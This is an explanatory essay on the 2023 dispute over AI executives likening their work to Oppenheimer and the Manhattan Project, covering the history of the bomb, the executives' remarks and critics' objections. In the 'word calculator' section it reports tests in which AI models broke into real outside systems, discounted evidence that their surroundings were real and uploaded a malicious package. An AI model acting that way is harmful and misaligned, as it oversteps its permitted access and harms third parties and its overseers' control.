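# Objections to AI executives' comparisons of themselves with Oppenheimer

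## Who compared AI to the atomic bomb in 2023, and who objected

In 2023 some people in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry compared their work to the making of the atomic bomb, and some writers objected that the comparison was false, self-serving or both. The comparison was already some years old, but it reached a general audience that summer because Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in the United States on 21 July. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on text to predict what comes next.

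People who compare AI to the atomic bomb may mean different things. An Oppenheimer comparison likens an AI developer's role, choices or guilt to those of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. A Manhattan Project framing presents AI development as an effort of the same kind, scale or urgency as the wartime programme that included the laboratory. A speaker can easily make one without the other, and much of the 2023 dispute was about which of them the executives had made.

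### Oppenheimer and the bomb

The American atomic bomb project began in August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning him about Germany and explaining that a chain reaction in uranium would probably soon be possible and might lead to bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard had drafted most of the letter. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942 under the name Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, which at its height employed more than 100,000 people at factories and laboratories across the country. Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the weapons. They tested the first on 16 July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. In August American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

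Oppenheimer was famous and uneasy after the war. In 1947 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the physicists "have known sin". He also chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons from the Army. In 1949 they advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. His old communist associations and his advice on the hydrogen bomb both counted against him, and the Commission revoked his security clearance, ending his career in government. The government voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. His testimony at the hearing included the line that AI researchers have since returned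 to most: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it after the technical success.

### What the executives said

There were four kinds of comparison in 2023. Some speakers compared themselves to Oppenheimer, some compared the size of their projects to that of the Manhattan Project, and some compared the danger of their technology to that of nuclear weapons. Sometimes an outsider, usually a journalist, made the comparison for them.

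The most quoted remark concerns size. On 31 March 2023 the New York Times published a profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that drew on an interview from 2019. According to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023), which relays the passage, Altman compared his company to the Manhattan Project over a glass of sweet wine. He called the wartime effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". The wording is odd, since it measures the Manhattan Project against OpenAI and not the other way round, but the second half makes it a statement about what the company hoped to become. The date matters too. Altman said this about three years before ChatGPT existed, so he can hardly have been using the bomb to sell it. In 2023 he was telling the same newspaper that the hype over AI systems was "totally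 out of control for the short term", even if everything he hoped for proved right in the long run. (Hype, in this dispute, means claims about a technology's power that run ahead of the evidence, and the claims can be fearful as well as hopeful.)

In the same 2019 conversation, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." The most likely source is Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". If so, the paraphrase changes the subject from discoveries, which are there to be found whether anyone wants them or not, to technology, which somebody has to decide to build. Altman has also remarked that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April, according to YesPress' *Sam Altman*, an undated and rather admiring web profile. Altman doesn't claim Oppenheimer's place in history in either remark, though a reader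 may hear a hint of the comparison.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made the most prominent comparison of that summer. Palantir sells data-analysis software to the US and allied militaries and intelligence agencies. The New York Times published his opinion article, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), on 25 July, four days after the film opened. Karp retold the story of Los Alamos, quoted Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" line and the one about sin, and wrote, "We have now arrived at a similar crossroads in the science of computing". His "we" includes the engineers, the government and at times the whole country. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" appears only in the headline, which newspaper editors usually write. Karp went on to argue that the United States should build AI weapons, so his article is far more policy advocacy than confession.

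None of the executives whom the critics name likened themselves to Oppenheimer outright. Altman quoted Oppenheimer and compared the scale of the two projects, and Karp compared the two historical situations. The clearest example of someone in the field using Oppenheimer's words to explain their own work comes from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's language models possible. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to quote Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" line when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but that he had stopped. Several critics assume that an executive has cast himself as the tragic physicist. They may still be right about the effect of the executives' talk, but they have to infer it from what the executives did say.

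Comparisons between the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons were much more common, and the executives made those openly. In May 2023 the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence public statement, reproduced in full in *AI #14*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement concerns existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It does not specify how AI would do this, and a person could sign it while thinking that AI resembles a bomb in no other respect. Altman also wanted an international body to regulate AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. In the week of the film's release, Marketplace's *What our nuclear history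 can teach us about AI* (2023) called the comparison "unavoidable" and pointed to leaders at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic who had framed AI's risks in such terms.

Karp went further than putting AI and nuclear weapons on a shared list of dangers. He described the capabilities of the newest AI systems as less visible than the bomb's but "equally significant". According to Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'*, his article also carried a graph that plotted the growth of AI models against that of nuclear weapons. On the graph, 50,000 kilotons of explosive power lined up with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Model size and explosive force have no common unit, so where they line up depends entirely on how one draws the axes.

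### A book on the shelves

Much of this talk drew on *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's Pulitzer Prize-winning 1986 history, which became popular again among people who work on AI before the film *Oppenheimer* came out. In May 2023 Rhodes appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular show in the field. The notes to the episode, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, list the similarities between AI progress and the Manhattan Project as the first topic. In August the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory published *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), whose author had "heard great things" about the book.

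Rhodes's book has its strongest following at Anthropic. Cory Weinberg's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (The Information, 2026) reports that it has become essential reading for the company's employees and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, counts it among his favourites. The employees' book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to San Francisco in late 2025. Amodei has said that he identifies with Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone else, helped start the American programme, and then campaigned to keep the technology under human control. Szilard's life offers more than Oppenheimer's to someone who wants both to build a dangerous technology early and to be the person who warned about it.

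Rhodes does not seem to share his readers' sense that AI is a historic development. He told Weinberg he was struck by the "moral panic side" of AI, the feeling that a new technology is going to destroy the world, which he said "[has] come up every time". He mentioned seventeenth-century preachers who called coal the devil's excrement. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Rhodes's examples do not quite prove Amodei wrong, since Rhodes's best-known book is about a technology that could destroy a large part of the world.

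An interest in the bomb need not come from vanity, either. Eight months before the film, the philosopher Toby Ord reviewed the bomb's history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. He studied it because the scientists of the 1940s knew in advance that their work might change the world and, in several countries, pursued it anyway, which is true of few other inventions.

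### Nolan and the journalists

Nolan did more than anyone to spread the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", the point at which scientists face the consequences of what they are making. While promoting the film in July 2023, he said that leading AI researchers had told him they were living through theirs. His account was second-hand, and he did not name the researchers, who may not have been executives. His account still spread. When Karp's article appeared, Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, called Karp the latest of many to draw the parallel and gave Nolan as the other example.

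Nolan himself was worried about nuclear weapons. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by Vice, he said he made the film partly because so little else reminds people of the "terrible situation" they are in. AI workers watched it as a film about themselves. In August the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had worked both on AI and at Los Alamos, gave a talk before a private screening to an audience that included many AI people, and published it as *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023).

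The most direct comparison of an executive to Oppenheimer was a New York Magazine profile published in September, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). Other writers compared the dangers of the technologies rather than the people. An opinion article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Oppenheimer's story is a cautionary tale in the age of AI*, compared the bomb's power to devastate with AI's potential to "assume control over our destiny". Another, Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, argued that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons and should not repeat the mistake. Neither writer had an AI company to promote, so objections to the motives of people selling AI do not apply to them, though an objection that the comparison itself is wrong would.

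### The objectors

The critics objected to different things and from different sides. Theodore Kim is a professor of computer science at Yale, and Shelly Lesher is a professor of physics at the University of Wisconsin, La Crosse. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, they complain of "AI executives and advocates" in general and link to the Times profile of Altman, among other pieces. They know the nuclear history well, but they wrongly blame the advisory committee for taking away Oppenheimer's clearance. He had chaired that committee, and the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance.

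Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, responded to Karp in *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI* (Omaar, 2023). She found some of his conclusions reasonable but rejected the analogy he used to reach them. She wanted the government to speed up the adoption of AI, a position very far from the politics of Kim and Lesher, who also objected to the comparison.

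Twitter posts by Altman and his OpenAI colleague Andrej Karpathy prompted the Vice article. After seeing the film, Altman complained that it "really missed the mark" as a way of inspiring children to become physicists. Karpathy had hoped for a kind of "Avengers of Science". Neither man was comparing himself to anyone. Vice's writer took the posts as evidence that people who warn of extinction had failed to notice that the film was about guilt.

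Emily Gorcenski, who trained as an aerospace engineer, fits least easily among the objectors. In *Oppenheimer and AI*, Gorcenski dismisses the idea of superintelligent machines killing everyone, but fears that AI could "rise far past the level of the bomb" in concentrating power among the wealthy. Gorcenski objects to technologists who quote Oppenheimer's remorse and carry on as before.

Most complaints about vanity are charges of self-mythologizing, which means telling one's own story so that one appears to be a figure of historic or tragic importance. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's inflated claims by warning about them. A writer who warns that chatbots are the new atomic bomb could be guilty of criti-hype while believing that he opposes the industry.

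| Author | Outlet | Date | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lesher | San Francisco Chronicle | July 2023 | AI companies borrow the prestige of wartime physics for a race driven by greed |
| Gorcenski | Personal website | 22 July 2023 | Technologists admire Oppenheimer's remorse without learning restraint from it |
| Omaar | Center for Data Innovation | Late July 2023 | AI is too limited, and its uses too varied, for the bomb to guide policy |
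| Vice (staff article) | Vice | Soon after 25 July 2023 | Chatbots are nothing like the bomb, and executives gain if people think they are |

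## The objection that the comparison flatters the speaker

### Borrowed prestige

Kim and Lesher think AI executives talk about the Manhattan Project because physics has a standing that software lacks. They describe the executives as "eager to borrow against the prestige of physics and its most notorious project". Most people know the project was enormous and that it worked. An executive who mentions it alongside his own company invites listeners to assume the same about the company without proof.

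People outside AI also make such comparisons. In Reboot's *On Oppenheimer*, a conversation among the editors of a technology newsletter, one editor calls "the Manhattan Project for X" a tired trope and wonders whether people who use it mean anything except that their project is more serious than the average start-up. Another suspects that they want billions of dollars in unconditional military funding.

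Kim and Lesher also point to parts of the history that executives who invoke the Manhattan Project rarely mention, including the refining of uranium. They argue that if one took the analogy seriously, human data would correspond to uranium ore, and the millions of badly paid people who label that data to the thousands of young women who refined the uranium.

Kim and Lesher's next complaint is weaker. Some technologists say that AI is more momentous than the bomb because today's AI systems can help to make stronger ones, whereas "nukes don't make stronger nukes". Kim and Lesher reply that nukes do, citing the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb does set off a hydrogen bomb, but it doesn't help anyone design one, and the technologists meant help with design.

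The charge of borrowed prestige is hard to test, because it concerns the effect on an audience and Kim and Lesher offer no evidence about audiences. The bomb is also not an obviously attractive association for a company. An executive who wanted only grandeur could have chosen the Apollo programme, which has the same reputation for size and brilliance but did not lead to the destruction of two cities. The executives who chose the bomb may really have been thinking about danger, or the danger may have been part of the appeal.

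### Guilt as a claim to credit

Six weeks before the film *Oppenheimer* opened, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) why people who build AI would warn that it might kill everyone. He answered with a line about Oppenheimer's remorse that he attributed to John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Someone who confesses that his work has endangered the world is also claiming that the work is important, but he sounds humble rather than vain. Andreessen thought this explained why the worried builders kept building, and he told readers to watch their actions and ignore their words.

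The line seems to come from the 1976 memoir of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it as something his close friend von Neumann used to say. Von Neumann had died in 1957, so the remark depends on Ulam's memory, and Andreessen makes it sound more like a direct retort than it probably was. The wording also varies. Charles Thorpe, a sociologist who has written a book about Oppenheimer, quotes it with "profess" instead of "confess" in *The author of ‘Oppenheimer’* (Thorpe, 2023). The historian Barton Bernstein notes in *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* (Bernstein, 2007) that von Neumann supported Oppenheimer at the 1954 security hearing despite their political differences.

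Thorpe thinks the joke is partly fair. He argues that Oppenheimer was "scripting his own tragic role" when he spoke of the bomb with anguish. Oppenheimer named the first test Trinity, after a sonnet by John Donne. Later in life he said the explosion had reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad-Gita, "I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds". His brother Frank, who was with him, remembered that they both said aloud, "It worked." Thorpe adds that Oppenheimer sometimes seemed to encourage the idea that the bomb was his personal creation, although it came out of a huge industrial and military operation in which some scientists felt like cogs. If Thorpe is right, an executive who adopts Oppenheimer's manner is imitating what was already partly a performance.

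It is less clear that Oppenheimer ever confessed to anything. Mark Wolverton, a biographer of his last years, argues in Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove* that Oppenheimer always rejected the picture of himself as a guilt-ridden scientist and held until he died that the bombings were tragic but necessary. According to a review in The New Atlantis of a different biography, people assumed that Oppenheimer meant the bomb when he spoke of sin, but when they asked him about it he said that he would do it again. Thorpe agrees that he went on defending the bombings. Oppenheimer thus spoke gravely about what physicists had done but declined to say that they should have done otherwise. That is quite close to the position of an AI executive who warns of extinction and carries on, and closer than the position of the weeping penitent Andreessen had in mind.

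Wolverton puts some of the blame on the public. He suggests that people who don't understand science find it comforting to think that scientists agonise over their work. If so, the demand for a tormented AI executive may come from journalists and readers at least as much as from executives. A magazine, for example, called Altman the Oppenheimer of our age.

Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and in March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. He dismisses professional AI safety researchers because they are "paid to be doomers", but by that reasoning readers should also discount an investor who makes money from optimism. He also calls AI quite possibly the most important and best thing that civilization has created. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as an ordinary computer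 program on the first page and as an infinitely compassionate tutor soon afterwards. Ten days after the essay appeared, Scott Galloway, a business professor and commentator, called the promise of salvation and the warning of extinction "two covers of the same song" in *Techno-Narcissism* (2023). He thought that both flattered the people who make AI, though he also thought AI was a huge breakthrough.

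Gorcenski makes a different complaint, that Oppenheimer's guilt lets everyone else off: "Oppenheimer felt bad so we don't have to." Gorcenski has often heard people who build weapons recite the Bhagavad-Gita line, and compares it to a sacrificial anode, a block of metal that engineers attach to a ship to corrode in place of the hull. Galloway says something similar about AI. If Dr. Frankenstein had warned everyone that his monster was unstable, he could have shrugged and said he told them so when it began throwing children into lakes. This objection seems to me sounder than Andreessen's because a person who warns about his own product is still responsible for it even if he is sincere, so the objection doesn't depend on guessing what anyone feels.

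Altman's and Karpathy's reactions to the film do not fit easily with this objection. Altman said he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, and that *The Social Network* had done this for start-up founders. This astonished Vice's writer, because that film is about the founding of Facebook and the emptiness of its founder's ambition. Karpathy said *Oppenheimer* had "lots of gems" but thought "the focus was elsewhere". At a private screening for engineers and start-up people in San Francisco, one of Reboot's editors heard audience members say they wanted more physics and less bureaucracy.

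Two posts about a film only weakly support Vice's charge that the industry lacks self-reflection. They are stronger evidence against the charge of self-mythologizing, because a man who saw himself as the film's tragic hero would be unlikely to complain that it had failed to inspire children.

### The wrong physicist

Kim and Lesher instead compare the executives to Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb and helped to inspire the title character of *Dr. Strangelove*. They liken the race to build ever larger language models to the Cold War race to build ever larger bombs. Teller also made extravagant promises. He promoted Project Plowshare, a scheme to use hydrogen bombs in civil engineering, including plans to blast a harbour in Alaska and a canal through the Negev Desert. Kim and Lesher see the same recklessness in the promise that AI will make everyone healthier and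 smarter.

The comparison with Teller is unkind, but it hardly lowers the speaker's stature, because Teller is also a historic figure and his weapon was far more powerful than Oppenheimer's. The two men were also more alike than their admirers like to think, and Bernstein writes that they "shared much in common". Teller refused to be called the father of the hydrogen bomb but jealously denied Ulam a share of the credit for its crucial idea, and Oppenheimer often disclaimed the same title for the atomic bomb but frequently took pride in his role.

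Kim and Lesher identify Google's AI ethics researchers as Oppenheimer's counterparts. Members of that team lost their jobs after trying to publish a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. According to Kim and Lesher, Google's pretext was that they had not followed its rules for prepublication review. (Google maintained that Timnit Gebru, the best known of them, had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her.) Kim and Lesher see this as a repeat of the Chevalier incident. Oppenheimer had been slow to report that his friend Haakon Chevalier had approached him on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and the government used the delay to end his career.

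Their statement that Oppenheimer "publicly opposed" the hydrogen bomb needs some correction. He discussed the arms race in public, but he advised against the bomb in a classified report that the General Advisory Committee (1949) sent to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commissioners treated it as "formal advice" in their memorandum on the question, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but the government kept most of the report secret until 1974.

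The advice was as strong as Kim and Lesher suggest. No member who attended would endorse a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it should never be produced and might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it. But Oppenheimer's dissent was limited to one weapon and did not last. The same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, and Wolverton describes in Broad Street Review how Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb when someone found a better design.

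The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) revoked Oppenheimer's clearance by four votes to one. Kim and Lesher make the Chevalier matter sound like a minor delay in reporting, but the Commission's majority had a more serious complaint. Oppenheimer waited eight months to report Chevalier's approach, told an Army intelligence officer a story that he later called a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies", and refused for almost four months to name Chevalier.

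There is also good reason to doubt the majority's statement that it attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary who voided the decision in 2022, found that the Commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy", as The Columbian reported. Kim and Lesher are therefore right on the point most important to their argument, that officials used a security matter to punish him for his advice.

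The Google researchers resemble Oppenheimer in how their employer treated them, if one accepts their side of the story, but not in the work they had done. Oppenheimer had directed the work and delivered the weapon before he objected to its successor, while the ethics researchers' job was to find problems in models that other people were building. Gorcenski puts Gebru and Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook, in Oppenheimer's position, and warns that employers dispose of people once they stop being useful. That describes Oppenheimer's fall fairly well. But calling a whistleblower the real Oppenheimer also borrows the prestige of physics, as the executives' comparisons do, though it may be for a better cause.

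### Duty and greed

Finally, Kim and Lesher contrast motives. They say terrified Jewish refugees at Los Alamos raced to build the bomb before Hitler could, out of "a sense of duty and patriotic responsibility", while venture capitalists and hedge fund managers in AI are cashing in on a fad. Gorcenski agrees about the greed, and thinks AI researchers could be working on climate change or pandemics instead.

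The fear of Hitler was real, but it doesn't explain why the work continued once Germany was no longer a threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, left on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others thought the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

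Rotblat gave his account forty years later and presented himself as its hero. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), reports a biographer's argument that the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and a diplomatic quarrel over French scientists had made it convenient to remove non-British members from the British team. He also went on teaching nuclear physics to people who he knew would work on Britain's bomb. Wellerstein doesn't think any of this casts doubt on Rotblat's convictions, but it does make him a less perfect example of a man who walked away on principle.

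Rotblat's description of his colleagues doesn't depend on why he left, though, and CERN Courier, a physics magazine, also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission and had escaped from Nazi Germany, is a clearer example of refusal. According to a later essay in Scientific American, when she was asked to join the project she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!"

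So curiosity and ambition drove scientists in 1945, as well as duty. The scientists at Los Alamos had no prospect of a fortune, and Kim and Lesher are right that this is a large difference. But they don't believe that greed explains everyone in AI. In the same article they write that scientists who fear extinction carry on because they feel powerless to stop the technology, having seen what happened to someone of Oppenheimer's stature. Those scientists may be mistaken about being powerless, but that is a different failing from greed.

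### Whether the worry is sincere

A claim can flatter the person who makes it and still be true. Andreessen concedes this when he writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that one has to consider their arguments. Motives matter most when a speaker asks listeners to trust him, as when an executive says he has seen something alarming in an unreleased system. Listeners can judge his comparison of AI to the bomb for themselves, because they know the history of the bomb as well as he does.

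Some people who draw the parallel also have little to gain from it. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he spoke freely about the dangers, so his actions matched his words, as Andreessen asks. Although one could object that he gained a great deal of attention, he hardly needed to confess guilt to claim credit for the work, since he had already shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for it.

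People who keep working on AI despite such fears are the harder cases. Nielsen told an audience of AI workers about a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why he or she worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Andreessen assumes that people who warn of catastrophe and keep building can't mean what they say, but this person apparently did, and kept building for reasons that had nothing to do with looking important. Nielsen had had milder versions of the same conversation several times. He found some people's justifications carefully thought out, but too many self-serving or self-deceiving.

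Michael Nielsen suggested that his listeners try to understand the choices of the bomb's makers from the inside before judging them, and he offered several as models. The forum post *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* reproduces his sketches. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, probably out of conscience, and Nielsen thinks they made a terrible mistake. Robert Wilson joined the project because he had thought hard about the German threat. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, and regretted staying. In Nielsen's account, Oppenheimer genuinely feared the Nazis and also wanted success. His later remarks about technical sweetness sound to Nielsen like "someone looking for self-justification".

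Nielsen admired Rotblat most, partly because Rotblat didn't expect his departure to affect the project. Many AI workers reason that the technology will arrive with or without them, so they may as well take part. Rotblat could have reasoned the same way, but he left and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, an arms control forum that earned him a share in the Nobel Peace Prize. His example doesn't show that resigning usually works, and Nielsen didn't tell anyone in the room to resign. He said that being asked to compare AI with the Manhattan Project had made him uncomfortable, and that he wasn't yet confident which choices to recommend.

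## The objection that the comparison exaggerates what AI can do

Critics who say that AI is nothing like the bomb may mean that the AI of 2023 was weak, or that AI is a different kind of thing from a weapon, however capable it becomes. Several argued both. The two claims need to be considered separately because three years of progress could make the first outdated but would not affect the second.

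### The word calculator

Vice made this objection most bluntly. It called ChatGPT a "word calculator" that seemed to work less well the longer it was switched on, and contrasted it with a 1961 Soviet hydrogen bomb test whose blast wave circled the planet three times. "Word calculator" was a fair description of much of what ChatGPT did in July 2023, when it wrote fluently but made a lot of mistakes.

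A calculator, though, only applies methods people already know, and by 2026 AI models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

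Vice was comparing ChatGPT with a weapon, and a proof doesn't hurt anyone, so the security tests of 2026 are more relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. These incidents did trivial harm compared with any bomb, but they involved skills that Vice's description doesn't allow for.

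Vice's criticism of Karp's graph, which compared explosive yield with model parameters, has held up better. A kiloton is roughly the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, so a bomb's yield is a good guide to what it will destroy. A parameter count measures a model's size, and the nearest equivalent for a bomb would be its weight. Nor is the larger of two models always better. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text.

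One could fairly compare how fast the two quantities grew, since a growth rate doesn't depend on the unit. Yields rose from about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima to about 50,000 in the Soviet test 16 years later, doubling about every 17 months. But that comparison couldn't show that any particular model was as powerful as any particular bomb. Vice also made a slip when it complained that the graph likened faulty software to the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The graph's 50,000 kilotons match the 1961 test, which was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and destroyed no city.

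When Kim and Lesher called AI "the next big Silicon Valley fad", they were talking about money as much as capability. Three years later, AI has not passed the way a fad does. They could still be right that many investors were merely cashing in. A technology can last and still ruin investors who overpaid for a share of it, as railways did in the 1840s.

Omaar's claim was more careful and is easier to check. Omaar wrote that what AI could do was "still very limited" and that society was probably "decades or more away" from widespread use of AI in areas such as self-driving cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.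 The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

This is a working business, and it arrived much sooner than a reader of Omaar's article would have expected, but adoption isn't yet widespread. Those 270 million miles, accumulated over years, are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a single year. It is too early to know whether Omaar was too pessimistic by a decade or more.

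The bigger problem is her inference that, because self-driving cars were far off, talk of existential risk was "entirely speculative". This assumes that AI would master driving before it could do anything really dangerous. But progress in driving was a poor guide to progress elsewhere, since models learned to break into computers and settle open problems in mathematics while self-driving cars still had trouble with roadworks.

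### One outcome or many

Omaar's other argument, that AI has a wider range of outcomes than a bomb, applies however capable AI is. A bomb, she wrote, has a "straightforward and extreme binary outcome". If someone detonates it, it causes immense destruction, and otherwise "the world remains the same". AI has many uses, and most of its dangers come paired with benefits. A language model that could suggest a biological weapon could also help to design drugs. Software that makes deepfakes can also simulate medical conditions for doctors to practise on.

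The part about bombs is wrong. Undetonated bombs shaped the whole Cold War, because each side planned around what the other could do with them. She also compares a single product with an entire technology. The fair counterpart to AI is nuclear fission, which powers reactors as well as bombs. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, made that comparison in his interview with Marketplace. He said that people now see nuclear weapons as wholly negative, but that in the 1940s fission looked like "a double-edged sword".

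Matthews still agreed with Omaar's main point. He thought the most important difference was that AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that changes everything around it, as electricity and the telephone did. Fission changed little besides how people get energy. Unlike Omaar, he concluded that AI's usefulness makes it harder to regulate, because people will be reluctant to restrain something they rely on. AI's many uses suggest that it is unlike a bomb, but not that it is safer.

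Matthews found the parallel good in two other respects: the speed of development and the unease of the people doing the work. Scientists first split the nucleus in late 1938, and less than seven years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. He thought AI gave people a similar feeling of something moving faster than they could keep up with. Most of the self-doubt at Los Alamos came after the bomb existed, however, while AI researchers are worrying as they build.

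*AI researchers' challenges*, published in the machine learning newsletter Interconnects, adds two technical differences between AI and the bomb. The bomb's makers had a clear target as soon as they heard about fission, whereas nobody can say exactly what AI research is aiming at or which measurement should cause alarm. Nuclear materials also give off radiation that inspectors can detect, while a large AI project looks much like any other heavy use of computers. Better models have not removed either difference. Both count against treating AI as a bomb, but neither makes AI less dangerous, and the lack of a physical signature probably makes it more dangerous.

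Omaar also leaves out harm that nobody chose. In her examples, a person decides whether to use AI well or badly, as a government decides whether to drop a bomb. But the testers whose models broke into real companies had not decided to use AI badly. An AI system can misread its situation and carry on with its task, which a bomb cannot do.

### Whether nukes make stronger nukes

Kim and Lesher answered the line that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", which they attribute to an unnamed technologist, by pointing to the hydrogen bomb. Their physics is sound. A hydrogen bomb has at least two stages inside one heavy case. The first is a fission bomb. When it explodes, its X-rays fill the case before the blast can wreck the rest of the device, and they heat the surface of the second stage so fiercely that the surface boils away. As the material flies outwards, the recoil crushes what remains, rather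 as if rockets were firing on every side. Under that pressure and heat, heavy forms of hydrogen fuse and release far more energy than the first stage did. A second stage can set off a third in the same way, so designers can in principle make the bomb as large as they like. The first full test, in November 1952, yielded about 10,000 kilotons, some 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. (Kim and Lesher's "thousands of times" is true only of the very largest.)

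The technologist's point was about design, though, and the staging does not help with that. The best case for Kim and Lesher is that designers did learn something from fission bombs. In May 1951 American scientists used one to ignite a small quantity of fusion fuel and learned from the measurements, but they still did the learning themselves, at human speed.

The chain reaction inside a fission bomb is much closer to what the technologist had in mind. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which may split others. If each fission causes *k* more on average, the first leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and explodes if *k* is above one. AI research could also either die away or accelerate, because each advance helps researchers find the next but leaves harder discoveries to make. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit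 organisation that evaluates AI systems, discussed in July 2026 whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

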